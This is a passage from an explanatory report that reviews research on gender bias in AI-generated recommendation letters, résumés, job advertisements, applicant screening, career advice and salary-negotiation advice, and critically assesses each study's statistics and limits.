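Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, looked for such differences in letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. In the first of two settings, they gave ChatGPT only a name, gender, age and occupation, and collected 120 letters. Agentic words had higher odds of appearing in letters about men than in letters about women (odds ratio 1.18), while communal words had slightly lower odds (0.91). These gaps are only suggestive because the sample was so small.

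In the second setting, the researchers supplied biographies from Wikipedia and changed only the names and gendered words, so that each could describe a man or a woman. This setting is closer to how people ask for letters. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, then used software to label each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

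Both models used a larger share of agentic sentences in letters for men, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, and Alpaca's were more formal. However, the agentic gap was small compared with the variation among letters. If half of the letters were for each gender, the published test results imply a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation for both models. If one man's letter and one woman's were picked at random, the man's would have the larger agentic share about 58% of the time.

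Wan and colleagues also used a second program to check whether the biography supported each sentence in a letter, and counted unsupported sentences as invented. From one biography, ChatGPT invented the details that a woman was "a true joy to be around" and that a man had "natural talent". They concluded that invention amplifies gender bias, partly because the invented sentences in women's letters were less agentic than the letters as a whole.

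Their tests don't establish this. For women, they tested only whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letter, and for men, only whether they were more agentic. The test for men gave a p-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the difference ran strongly the other way, so the invented sentences were less agentic for men too. To show amplification, the researchers would have had to find a wider gap between men and women in the invented sentences than in the rest of the letters.

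Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found a less clear pattern in 1,400 letters from GPT-3.5. Most of the letters came from combining six short requests, such as one for a letter for "an early career award", with 100 historically male and 100 historically female names. The requests contained no facts about the person, so the model invented everything. It praised Abigail's "willingness to help others" and Nicholas's "exceptional research abilities".

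For four of the six requests, letters for women contained more communal words or more of the words that guides tell letter writers to avoid. Women received fewer agentic words than men in letters for an early career award and a kind colleague award, but more in response to longer versions of the same two requests. Letters for a research position showed no difference in agentic words.

The choice of names also mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues generated 100 letters each for Mary and James for the early career award, Mary received more agentic words than James, although women's names as a group had received fewer than men's. The results of a study that compares only one woman's name with one man's may therefore be particular to those names.

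### Whether the gap has shrunk

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, returned to the question with software that they report labelled 92% of test sentences correctly, compared with 66% for the software in the 2023 study. They tested GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. For each text, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones.

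All three models tended to use more agentic language for men than for women. Letters were most agentic for White people and least agentic for Black people. In professor reviews, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black women.

Wan and Chang say that generated letters are more biased than human-written ones, but they could not find a large public collection of human letters. They substituted the biography-based letters from the 2023 study, which language models had also written. The comparison suggests that a model stereotypes more when it has fewer facts to work with, though the two sets of letters also came from partly different models.

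They also tried telling the models to show no bias in agentic language. This reduced their overall measure of unequal treatment for Llama 3, increased it for Mistral and barely changed it for GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors, the instruction turned a 5.6-point lead for men into a 16.8-point lead for women. Kazemi and colleagues saw similar overcorrection when they asked models for balanced characters in scripts.

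These models are all old now. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a newer one in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. In October 2025 they asked GPT-5 for letters supporting applicants for training posts in orthopaedic surgery, where women are about 8% of practising surgeons. They wrote 30 descriptions of an applicant's relationship with a mentor and used each one once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric".

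Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, while communal words made up 0.86% of hers and 0.88% of his. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. Hannah's letters contained more words about communication, but only by little more than half a word in a letter of about 300 words. When the researchers repeated the test with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, letters for women contained about one and a half more words about helping and cooperating.

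Even these small differences may be accidental. Mao and colleagues compared 30 features of the letters in each of the two tests, not counting words that directly state gender. They found four significant results in the 60 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about three.

The gap in ChatGPT's letters has therefore probably shrunk. Mao and colleagues used the same lists of agentic and communal words as Kaplan and colleagues, and did not find the communal gap that GPT-3.5 had shown for most requests. But they also gave the model more information, so it had less to invent, and the improvement may not all be due to the newer model. With 30 pairs of letters, they could reliably detect only medium-sized differences, and might have missed a gap as small as the one in the 2023 letters. They also tested only one model, one profession and one pair of gendered names.

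### German résumés without names

A model can stop using stereotyped praise and still write differently about women and men. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Qwen 3 turn each combination into a résumé. The résumés showed no consistent gender difference across the models in their use of words from standard agentic and communal lists.

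After the names were removed and gendered job titles were replaced with neutral forms, a simple statistical program could still identify the gender of the original name in 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. Guessing would be right half the time. The program could hardly tell whether the original name was German or Turkish.

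Much of the gender signal came from a choice between near-synonyms. German has a neutral word for a skilled worker, *Fachkraft*, and two gendered ones, *Fachmann* for a man and *Fachfrau* for a woman. GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachkraft* in women's résumés and *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* in men's. Merging the two gendered words into one neutral form didn't hide this difference, because the merged form was still more common in men's résumés.

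A recruiter would probably not think less of someone for being a *Fachkraft*, but software trained on past hiring decisions could learn to treat the word as a sign of gender, even if the employer had removed every name. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover gender from a résumé is not evidence of biased hiring.

### Performance reviews

The evidence is weaker for reviews than for letters. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write short student evaluations of two invented university teachers, Mary Woods and John Woods, in six subjects. The prompts did not describe how either of them taught. Mary's evaluations more often used words about being approachable and supportive, and John's about being entertaining.

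Huang reads this as a contrast between communal and agentic language, though being entertaining is not obviously a form of leadership. The comparison also rests on two names, which the Mary and James letters suggest is too few. Wan and Chang generated professor reviews using more names and compared them with a sample of student reviews from RateMyProfessors. The gender gap in agentic language was larger in the generated reviews than in the students' own.

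A model's writing may also depend on how the user phrases the request. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. They then gave both versions to four models, all now dated.

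The requests with phrasing associated with women generally led to plainer, less formal documents. In most comparisons, the models' copying of the request's style explained only a small part of the difference. Asking for a woman's or a man's name at the end of the document had almost no effect, so a test that changed only the name would have missed the pattern.

It isn't clear that this harms anyone. A plain email may be better than an ornate one, and men who write "maybe we could" would be treated the same way. But if managers prefer formal writing, an employee who phrases requests tentatively could end up with a weaker self-assessment or application than a colleague with the same record.

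None of these studies examined reviews that managers wrote about real employees with a model's help. Huang cites earlier research on human-written reviews, in which women were less likely than men to receive specific advice on how to improve. The experiments with language models can't show whether a model's help makes managers' reviews better or worse, or affects pay and promotion. Student evaluations are a poor substitute, since a manager knows the employee's work and can correct what the model writes.

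### One system that writes and rates résumés

A generated résumé can disadvantage someone through its invented facts as well as its wording. Reese (2025), in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, describes a *Nature* study in which Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male and female names. ChatGPT gave the women work histories that made them younger and less experienced than the men.

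The researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés it had written. It gave the highest ratings to older men, even when the men's and women's résumés were based on the same information.

This result is hard to defend as accurate. According to Reese, working women and men are broadly the same age. But the 1.4 million online images and videos the researchers studied showed women as younger than men, especially in well-paid and prestigious jobs. ChatGPT's résumés resembled these portrayals more than they resembled the workforce.

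The study also shows how two steps of a feedback loop, skewed output and unequal treatment, can occur within one product. Here the model takes its own output as input, so the output doesn't have to influence a person first.

Suppose a model writes résumés for a woman and a man from the same information, but gives her six years of experience and him eight. It then rates both résumés by a rule that ignores names and awards one point for every two years, so she scores three and he scores four. A paired audit, which compares the ratings of identical résumés under different names, would find no bias. A check for agentic and communal words might find none in the writing either. The gap would appear only in a test that ran the writing and rating steps together.

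This also means that name-based screening audits aren't enough to show whether chatbots disadvantage women. A chatbot that slightly favours women when the résumés are identical could still rank them lower if it had first written them résumés with shorter careers.

Most job applicants would notice if a chatbot invented their work history. If a woman enters the dates of every job, the model has little room to portray her as younger or less experienced than she is. The danger is greater when the information is vague, such as when recruitment software turns a few answers on a form into a candidate profile that the applicant never sees. Leininger and colleagues told their models to make realistic assumptions where details were missing, and developers of commercial products might do the same.

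The experiment also did not show a complete loop, which would require the ratings to affect whom employers hire or the generated résumés to influence later models.

### Whether the wording changes selection

Skewed letters can change an occupation only if they alter who gets the job. The person signing the letter must first keep the model's wording, and *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined this kind of transfer in student writing. The people choosing between applicants must then respond to that wording, and the evidence on whether they do comes from letters that people wrote themselves.

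In a 2009 study of recommendation letters in academia, Madera, Hebl and Martin found that letter writers used more communal adjectives for women and more agentic ones for men. Wan and colleagues cite the study, along with later research, as evidence that readers consider people more hireable when a letter describes them in agentic terms. If so, a model that writes more agentic letters for men would give them an advantage even when the facts are the same.

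But applicants who seem more hireable are not always hired. Wan and colleagues also say that the 2009 study linked gendered wording to men's greater success in obtaining medical residencies (hospital training posts), which is doubtful because the study concerned academia. Real letters also describe people who differ in more than gender. If applicants with communal letters are less successful, the cause may be the wording, or the writers may have had fewer achievements to report.

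Human letters may no longer differ much by gender. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* compared 239 letters for women and 192 for men applying for neurology residencies, and found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. Mao and colleagues cite a review that reached a similar conclusion about orthopaedic surgery. If people already write similar letters for women and men, a biased model could introduce a gender gap.

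Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, found traces of gender in 8,992 letters for an anaesthesiology residency. After changing all the male words to female ones, they trained language models to guess each applicant's gender. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women. The best model was right up to 68% of the time, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "man" would have done slightly better. The researchers put more weight on a score that counts both genders equally, and say their models beat chance on it. They did not test whether the traces affected who was selected.

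A direct test would be to send selection committees letters that report the same facts in different words, and compare whom they invite to interview. The differences in wording would need to be as small as those in current models' letters. Mao and colleagues doubt that a reader would notice the differences they found.

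## Job advertisements and who applies

A reference letter describes someone who has already applied for a job, but an advertisement can affect who applies. AI-written advertisements, like the opening example's draft asking for "driven" and "competitive" engineers, can make engineering more male only if models use gendered wording, that wording changes who applies, and the change is large enough to alter who gets the job.

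### The wording of real advertisements

Models learn to write job advertisements from existing ones online, whose wording differs between occupations. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) counted stereotypically masculine and feminine words in 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words, such as "competitive" and "leader", made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs such as nurse and bookkeeper. In 3,640 advertisements for student placements, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91%. The share of feminine words, such as "support" and "understand", did not differ significantly in either sample.

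These gaps are consistent but small. In a 300-word advertisement, the larger one amounts to less than one extra masculine word. A model that matched real advertisements would write much as recruiters already do, so it would put off more women than they do only if it exaggerated the pattern.

Models can write in either style. For an experiment in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, draft 20 agentic advertisements and 20 communal ones. But they told it which style to use and then edited the drafts by hand, so this doesn't show what a recruiter would get after typing only a job title. To show that a model exaggerates, researchers would have to compare its advertisements with human ones for the same jobs. The shift towards women in chatbots' stories is a poor guide, because an advertisement has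 no main character whose gender could change.

### An experiment with AI-written drafts

In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) offered a first draft written by a language model to a random half of new employers who wanted to post a job on an online labour market. Those employers were 20% more likely to post the job and spent 40% less time writing. Their posts attracted 5% more applications but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire.

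The extra posts and the lower hiring rate roughly cancel out. If 100 employers would have posted without the drafts and 50 would have hired someone, then with the drafts 120 post and about 49 hire. In a later account of the experiment, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton attribute the extra posts to employers who were less serious about hiring, and describe the AI-assisted posts as more generic and less informative.

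The main results count all applicants together, so they don't show whether the drafts attracted a smaller share of women. Generic wording could raise or lower that share. It might contain fewer words like "dominant", but it might also leave out the working hours, which matter to people who look after children.

Employers have good reason to use AI drafts of job advertisements because they save time, and any bias in the drafts matters more as more employers use them. An employer can delete wording that seems too masculine, but Wiles and Horton cite research in which people sometimes accepted AI suggestions worse than what they would have produced alone.

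### How appealing women find the jobs

Gaucher and colleagues also tested how people respond to gendered wording. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six jobs, including engineer, nurse and estate agent. A hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment" in the masculine version and "committed to providing top quality health care" in the feminine one.

Forty-three psychology students guessed what percentage of workers in each advertised job were women. Their guesses averaged 43% for the masculine versions and 49% for the feminine ones. In the next experiment, 63 women found the masculine versions less appealing, rating them 4.16 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.50 for the feminine versions. This was true whether or not the job was male-dominated, so masculine wording made nursing less attractive too. In the last experiment, 118 women each read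 one version of the estate agent advertisement. The masculine version received an average rating of 3.86 and the feminine one 4.34. Women who read the masculine version also expected to fit in less well at the company, but felt just as capable of doing the job as those who read the feminine one.

The wording in these experiments was far more gendered than in real advertisements. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, nearly nine times their share in real advertisements for male-dominated jobs. The difference in wording between the masculine and feminine versions was about 30 times the difference between real advertisements for male- and female-dominated jobs. Even so, women's ratings of the two versions differed by half a point or less.

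Answers about hypothetical jobs can also exaggerate effects on real behaviour. *What job would you apply to?* asked 5,679 people in five Latin American countries to choose between pairs of advertisements for the same job. Describing skills in neutral instead of masculine terms raised the chance that people chose an advertisement by about 40 percentage points. Because the jobs were otherwise identical, people may have had only the wording to choose by. Real job seekers also weigh pay, location and the chance of success, and applying takes them time. The effect was about the same size for women and men, so even if it carried over to real applications, it might hardly change women's share of them.

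### What happens to real applications

The largest study of real job seekers found that gendered wording in job postings had almost no effect on who responded. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, scored the wording of about 296,000 postings on a North American recruiting platform. They analysed more than 590,000 enquiries to recruiters, rather than applications, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*.

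MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that when a posting's wording was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that a woman rather than a man enquired was 0.3% higher. The 0.3% could mean percentage points or a share of the original probability, but the effect is tiny either way. If women had sent 40% of the enquiries, their share would have risen to 40.3% at most.

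Castilla and Rho then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. About 1,500 people clicked to learn more about a part-time research job, and each was randomly shown a description with masculine, feminine or neutral wording. The wording did not significantly affect women's chance of applying, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If half of the participants were women, about 250 women saw each description, enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 percentage points or more.

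Two Canadian comparisons found larger effects. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* describes a study by Joyce He and Sonia Kang of more than 500 postings from one large employer. Women were 41% of applicants when a posting had less masculine wording than average, and 34% when it had more. But the postings were for different jobs, and the jobs with more masculine wording may have attracted fewer women anyway.

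He and Kang also removed the gendered words from an investment firm's regular advertisement for an entry-level job. They compared applications from the 22 months before the change with those from the 10 months after, and the proportion of applicants who were women rose by 4%. That is a substantial effect if it means percentage points, but if it means 4% of the original proportion, and a third of applicants were women, the rise is only 1.3 points. The job stayed the same, but anything else that changed over those years could have contributed.

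Averages for all women could also hide differences between groups of women. *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025), a commentary on He and Kang's published article, calls for research on whether the effects of such wording differ among groups of women and men, including by race.

### Job titles in Spanish and German

The strongest experimental evidence comes from languages in which most job titles have a grammatical gender. In Spanish, a male engineer is an *ingeniero* and a female one an *ingeniera*, and advertisements traditionally use only the masculine form. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, worked with a Latin American job board for technology workers. They randomly chose which of the 2,535 advertisements submitted over seven months in 2020 the board's staff would make gender-neutral, for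 example by writing *ingeniera/o*.

On average, the editing changed women's share of applicants by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to +1.3. But the effect depended on which other advertisements job seekers were likely to see. When staff had edited only about 20% of similar advertisements posted around the same time, neutral language raised women's share by 3.7 points, from a base of 14.6%.

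Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that women read gender-neutral language as a sign that an employer is unusually welcoming, and that this sign stops working once most employers use such language. In a second experiment, women trained for technology jobs responded more strongly to a gender-neutral advertisement when they had just seen one in the masculine form.

If this explanation is right, it limits the effect AI drafts could have. If most engineering firms used the same model and it put "competitive" in every advertisement, applicants would learn little about any one firm from the word. The word might still put women off engineering as a whole, but the experiment couldn't detect an effect that slow because it compared advertisements within one job market over a few months.

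A German experiment found a much larger effect. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, changed job titles on a major job platform from the masculine form to one that includes women. In business and management, applications from women rose by roughly 50%, while applications from men did not fall. For example, if women had been 30 of every 100 applicants, they would now be 45 of every 115, or 39%.

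A title may matter more than an adjective because job seekers see it before they open the advertisement, and women in this experiment were also more likely to click. So a model that defaults to masculine titles in German could affect applications far more than one that writes "competitive" in English. In the German résumés described earlier, models varied their use of gendered nouns.

### When the screener also reads the advertisement

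A language model that decides who suits a job also reads the advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave their 40 advertisements to six small open models and told each to act as a recruiter. The models rated how well each job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. Only the gender stated in the candidate's profile changed, between "Male" and "Female".

| Advertisement | Average score for women | Average score for men | Women's lead |
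|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

Women scored significantly lower with agentic advertisements than with communal ones. Men also scored lower, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women. However, they tested women and men separately, and a significant result for only one group doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

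Candidates compete with others for the same job, so the gap between women and men within each row matters most. Women scored slightly lower than men with agentic advertisements and higher, by a larger margin, with communal ones. If employers followed these scores, women would have an advantage in jobs with communal advertisements and a slight disadvantage in the others, which would tend to increase segregation.

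The wording may not have caused this pattern, because the two sets of advertisements were for different jobs. The agentic ones had titles such as "Senior Sales Strategist", and the communal ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". Hiding the titles made little difference, but the descriptions were still of different kinds of work, so the models may have responded to the duties instead of the adjectives.

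Kitahara and Yamaguchi avoided this problem in their test of race by using two versions of each advertisement with the same job title. One version included a promise of equal opportunities, and the other included requirements such as "seamless cultural fit". The average score for Black candidates fell from 8.45 with the first version to 6.25 with the second, while the average for White candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest average with both versions, so the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed a preference for the other groups.

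These models are small, and the instructions they are given may affect the result. In the Indian study of job advertisements, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found less stereotyping when they gave models less agreeable personas. But if larger models respond to wording in the same way, an employer could introduce bias by using one model to write the advertisement and another to screen applicants against it. A paired audit that used a single neutral advertisement and changed only the candidates' names would not detect this bias.

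### How much the workforce could change

More women applying leads to more women in the job only if employers hire them. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found suggestive evidence that neutral language also increased the share of women who reached later stages of hiring, but only some firms recorded those stages. They also cite research on Austria, where a 2005 reform effectively ended job advertisements that specified men or women, and the share of women hired rose for jobs previously advertised for men. This shows that advertisements can affect hiring, but specifying a man is much blunter than using the word "competitive", so it doesn't show that adjectives have the same effect.

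Hu, Denier and colleagues (2024), in *Language in job advertisements*, estimated how advertisements and the workforce affect each other in a feedback loop. They combined 28.6 million UK advertisements from 2018 to 2023 with official survey data on the workforce in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. They scored several types of wording from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). The last column of the table multiplies their two estimates to show the further change in women's share that a one-point rise would produce after one cycle of the loop.

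| Type of wording | Change in wording score when women's share rises by 1 point | Change in women's share when wording becomes 1 point more feminine | Returned to women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal traits, such as "caring" or "confident" | +0.283 | −0.260 | −0.07 |
| Skills and demands, such as social skills or speed | +0.197 | −0.096 | −0.02 |
| Family-friendliness, such as flexible work or long hours | +0.084 | +0.313 | +0.03 |
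| Gendered nouns and pronouns | −0.056 | −0.074 | +0.004 |

A positive number in the last column means the loop reinforces a change in women's share, and a negative number means it counteracts the change. Each round of the loop would produce a larger change than the last only if the number were above 1, and all of these are well below that. The strongest reinforcement comes from family-friendly wording, which may describe a real feature of the job. If so, rewriting the advertisement without changing the hours would achieve little.

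For personal traits, more feminine wording went with fewer women, the opposite of what Gaucher and colleagues would predict. This result may not be reliable. To separate cause from effect, Hu and colleagues used the length of each advertisement, which works only if length is related to women's share solely through the wording. But longer advertisements may come from larger employers or be for more senior jobs, and either could affect how many women work there.

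Adjectives in English-language advertisements probably have too weak an effect to sustain an occupational skew. In the earlier worked model, AI outputs lowered women's share of entrants from 40% to 36%. If enquiries led to jobs at the same rate for women and men, Castilla and Rho's estimate implies that advertisements would have to become about 13 standard deviations more masculine to cause the same drop. He and Kang's seven-point gap is larger than that drop, but it comes from comparing different jobs. The effect of wording could be larger where models choose between masculine and inclusive job titles, or where a second model scores applicants against the advertisement.

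## Career advice and teaching materials for young people

Career advice and lessons reach young people earlier than job advertisements do, while more occupations are still open to them. By the time someone reads an advertisement for a mechanical engineer, they have already chosen their school subjects and perhaps a degree. If a chatbot steers girls and boys with the same marks towards different jobs, it could change who trains for each one, and employers would not see that the advice had differed.

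### How many young people ask about careers

Most teenagers now use chatbots, but far fewer people seem to ask them about careers. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online-safety programme, published a survey in which 94% of 500 young people aged 11 to 17 used AI chatbots. FE Week, a British further-education newspaper, reports that nearly a fifth of UK students and graduates in the Prospects Early Careers Survey had used ChatGPT or Copilot for careers advice. The Star's *Artificial intelligence is prompting young people to rethink their career plans* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 18%, possibly from the same survey, and adds that 84% found such tools useful for professional guidance.

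Many of those students and graduates had already chosen a degree. According to FE Week, two thirds of 13-to-16-year-olds told the BBC they would use AI to help them get a job. This was only an intention, and they may have meant help with a CV rather than with choosing an occupation.

These figures suggest that direct advice could have only a limited effect. In the earlier worked model, w, the weight of model outputs in deciding who enters an occupation, was set at 0.2. If 18% of potential entrants ask a chatbot and its advice counts for half of their decision, w is only 0.09. Outputs that mirror the workforce would then lower women's share of entrants from 40% to 38.2%, rather than 36%. If the advice counts for a tenth of the decision, the share would fall only to 39.6%. However, the proportion who ask may have grown since the survey, and teaching materials also reach pupils who never use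 a chatbot.

### Different jobs for girls and boys

For its 2026 report *Same question, different answers*, the children's rights charity Plan International tested whether ChatGPT gives girls and boys different advice. According to the charity's Finnish press release, *Uusi selvitys* (2026), the researchers tested ChatGPT 5.3 before May 2026. They ran each prompt three times in a private browser window so that earlier chats and saved settings could not affect the answers. ChatGPT could still detect that the researchers were all in Britain, so its advice leaned towards British circumstances.

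The prompts were written as if by teenagers of different ages, genders and ethnic origins, with and without disabilities. ChatGPT typically suggested nursing, childcare and mental health work to users who identified as girls, and more often suggested work as doctors, paramedics or firefighters to boys. Infobae's *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026) gives the example of two 15-year-olds who said they wanted to help others: ChatGPT suggested the emergency services to the boy, and childcare and mental health to the girl.

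Either list would be a sensible answer to that question, so neither teenager would have reason to suspect a stereotype. The suggestions for girls follow real skews in nursing and childcare. Suggesting medicine for boys is harder to defend as accurate, since women make up about 42% of most kinds of physician in the US.

Three runs per prompt are too few to measure how large the difference is. Suppose that ChatGPT ignored gender, and that a tester compared its answer for a girl with its answer for a boy three times. The boy would get the more adventurous suggestion all three times in one case out of eight by chance. Across 20 questions, the tester would have a 93% chance of seeing this at least once. The press release describes a general pattern, which is more convincing than one such result, but it gives no counts for the career questions, so it is better evidence that such answers occur than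 of how often they occur.

*AI amplifies gender bias*, a larger study by the consultancy LLYC, analysed 9,600 recommendations for people aged 16 to 25, covering five models and 12 countries during 2025. Publimetro, a Colombian newspaper, reports that the models directed young women towards health and social sciences up to 75% more than young men, and directed men more often towards engineering. The 75% is a relative figure, so the absolute gap depends on the starting rate. If 20% of men received such a suggestion, for example, a 75% increase would mean that 35% of women did. The figure is also a maximum, so the typical gap was smaller.

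Luisa García, who coordinated the LLYC study, told Publimetro that "it is not AI that is biased, it is reality". This resembles the accuracy defence, but she added that AI both reflects and amplifies the protective treatment of women, and the accuracy defence can't justify amplifying it. LLYC's *Illusion of Equality* (2026), the study's report, warns that "what is repeated ends up seeming normal". That is a claim about the young people who read the advice, but LLYC analysed the models' answers.

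### Different ambitions in the same job

A chatbot can also suggest the same job to a woman and a man but encourage her to ask for less. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) analysed 86,000 answers to questions about negotiating a job offer. Their imaginary candidates were established professionals, not teenagers.

The first of two experiments used 6,000 open-ended requests from candidates who stated their gender. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720).

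In the second experiment, the researchers sent 20,000 requests to each of four models and signalled gender through first names, all stereotypically White, and matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the source of the $16,000 figure in press reports. Without Claude, the average gap works out to about $2,450. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap than on its average size.

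The amounts also varied a good deal among candidates of the same gender. The published effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than a randomly chosen one for a woman from the same model between 54% and 65% of the time, depending on the model.

Born and colleagues also asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The table shows some of the differences. An odds ratio above 1 means a model gave the item higher priority for women. The last column applies each ratio to an imaginary case.

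| Item to negotiate | Odds ratio, women against men | Women's lists per 100 with the item in the top ten, if 40 of men's had it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 60 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 52 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 33 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 30 |
| Stock options | 0.61 | 29 |

The candidates had not mentioned children or wanting to work from home. The researchers asked 500 US adults which items they associated with a family's breadwinner and which with its main carer. The models tended to give higher priority to carers' items for women and to breadwinners' items for men (a correlation of −0.71 between the two measures).

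One of the four models, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gender gap in the screening audit by Gao and colleagues, but it recommended lower salaries for women when used as an adviser. An employer that tests a model only as a recruiter therefore can't assume that it will treat women and men alike as a career coach.

TNW (2025) describes a study by Sorokovikova, Yamshchikov and colleagues in which, in one example, a model told a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same profile to ask for $400,000. That $120,000 gap is about 20 times the average in the second experiment by Born and colleagues. The variation by field is more informative than this single example. The gaps were largest in law and medicine, followed by business administration and engineering, and the models gave nearly identical advice in the social sciences.

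Plan International found a smaller gap for someone at the start of a career. In one test, ChatGPT advised a 19-year-old woman to ask for a salary of £26,000 and a man with the same profile to ask for £28,000. El Español's *Así perpetúa la IA los sesgos en los más jóvenes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT presented her figure as a "reasonable" base and his as "assertive optimisation".

Disability changed ChatGPT's pay advice in opposite directions for young men and women, according to tests reported by Infobae. In one test, ChatGPT told a young man that his disability should not affect his pay, and suggested a higher figure than it gave a man without one. It told no young woman this, and in two of three tests it advised a woman with a disability to ask for less than a woman without one. There were too few runs for a firm conclusion, but the results justify a larger test.

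Born and colleagues argue that these answers are statistical discrimination even if the averages behind them are right, because they apply a group's average to a person who has revealed nothing about her own preferences. Women may on average value flexible work more than men do, and a model that recommends a lower salary may be predicting what women in that job earn. But Born and colleagues also cite research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms converged once they understood the long-term cost in pay.

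The candidate asked what salary to request, not for a prediction. If she requests less because women earn less, she may help keep women's pay lower. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome.

Lower salary targets would widen pay gaps before they changed who does the job. They could affect an occupational skew indirectly, for example if lower pay led more women to leave the occupation. Advice such as ChatGPT's to the two 15-year-olds is more direct because it concerns which occupation to enter.

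### Gender stated, inferred or remembered

A chatbot can learn a user's gender because the user states it, as the teenagers in Plan International's tests did, or infer it from a name. In the study by Born and colleagues, the average gap was larger when names and pronouns signalled gender than when candidates stated it, but the two experiments used different prompts, so this doesn't show that names have the stronger effect. Pronouns also make gender fairly clear, so a test with names alone would better represent a student who only signs her message.

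Writing style is a subtler cue, and in the study by Van Koevering and Field it affected models' documents more than a name did. Style might also affect career advice if girls describe their abilities more modestly than boys do. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of ChatGPT and children's choices in science and technology, cites a finding that female science and technology students at German universities rated themselves lower than male students did, although their academic results did not differ. A chatbot that relied on such a student's self-assessment could give her less ambitious advice without guessing her gender.

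A chatbot may remember a user's gender from earlier conversations. OpenAI announced personalised responses for ChatGPT in April 2025, according to ZME Science. A girl who once mentioned her gender while asking about sport could then receive different career suggestions months later, even if she left it out of the new question. Plan International used private browser windows to prevent this, and Born and colleagues sent each request separately. Neither study therefore tested whether memory makes the advice more stereotyped, or less so because the chatbot knows more about the person.

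A user would find it hard to notice that a chatbot's career advice varied by gender. While an employer can compare the terms it offers to women and men, a female candidate never sees the advice that an otherwise identical man received. In Plan International's survey, 59% of boys and 52% of girls thought that AI treated everyone the same, though these percentages are rough because the survey covered only 99 young people.

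### Stories, explanations and essay feedback

Teaching materials can expose pupils to an occupational skew even when the model doesn't know their gender. A teacher who asks for a story about a hospital gives no information about the class, and every pupil reads the same story.

The available evidence comes from stories for general readers. *AI models like ChatGPT think all nurses are women* (Galvin, 2024) describes a study of thousands of generated stories about medical staff, in which nearly all the nurses were women. Women were also overrepresented among the doctors but were less likely to be chief physicians. A teacher who checked only whether the stories included female doctors would miss this difference in rank.

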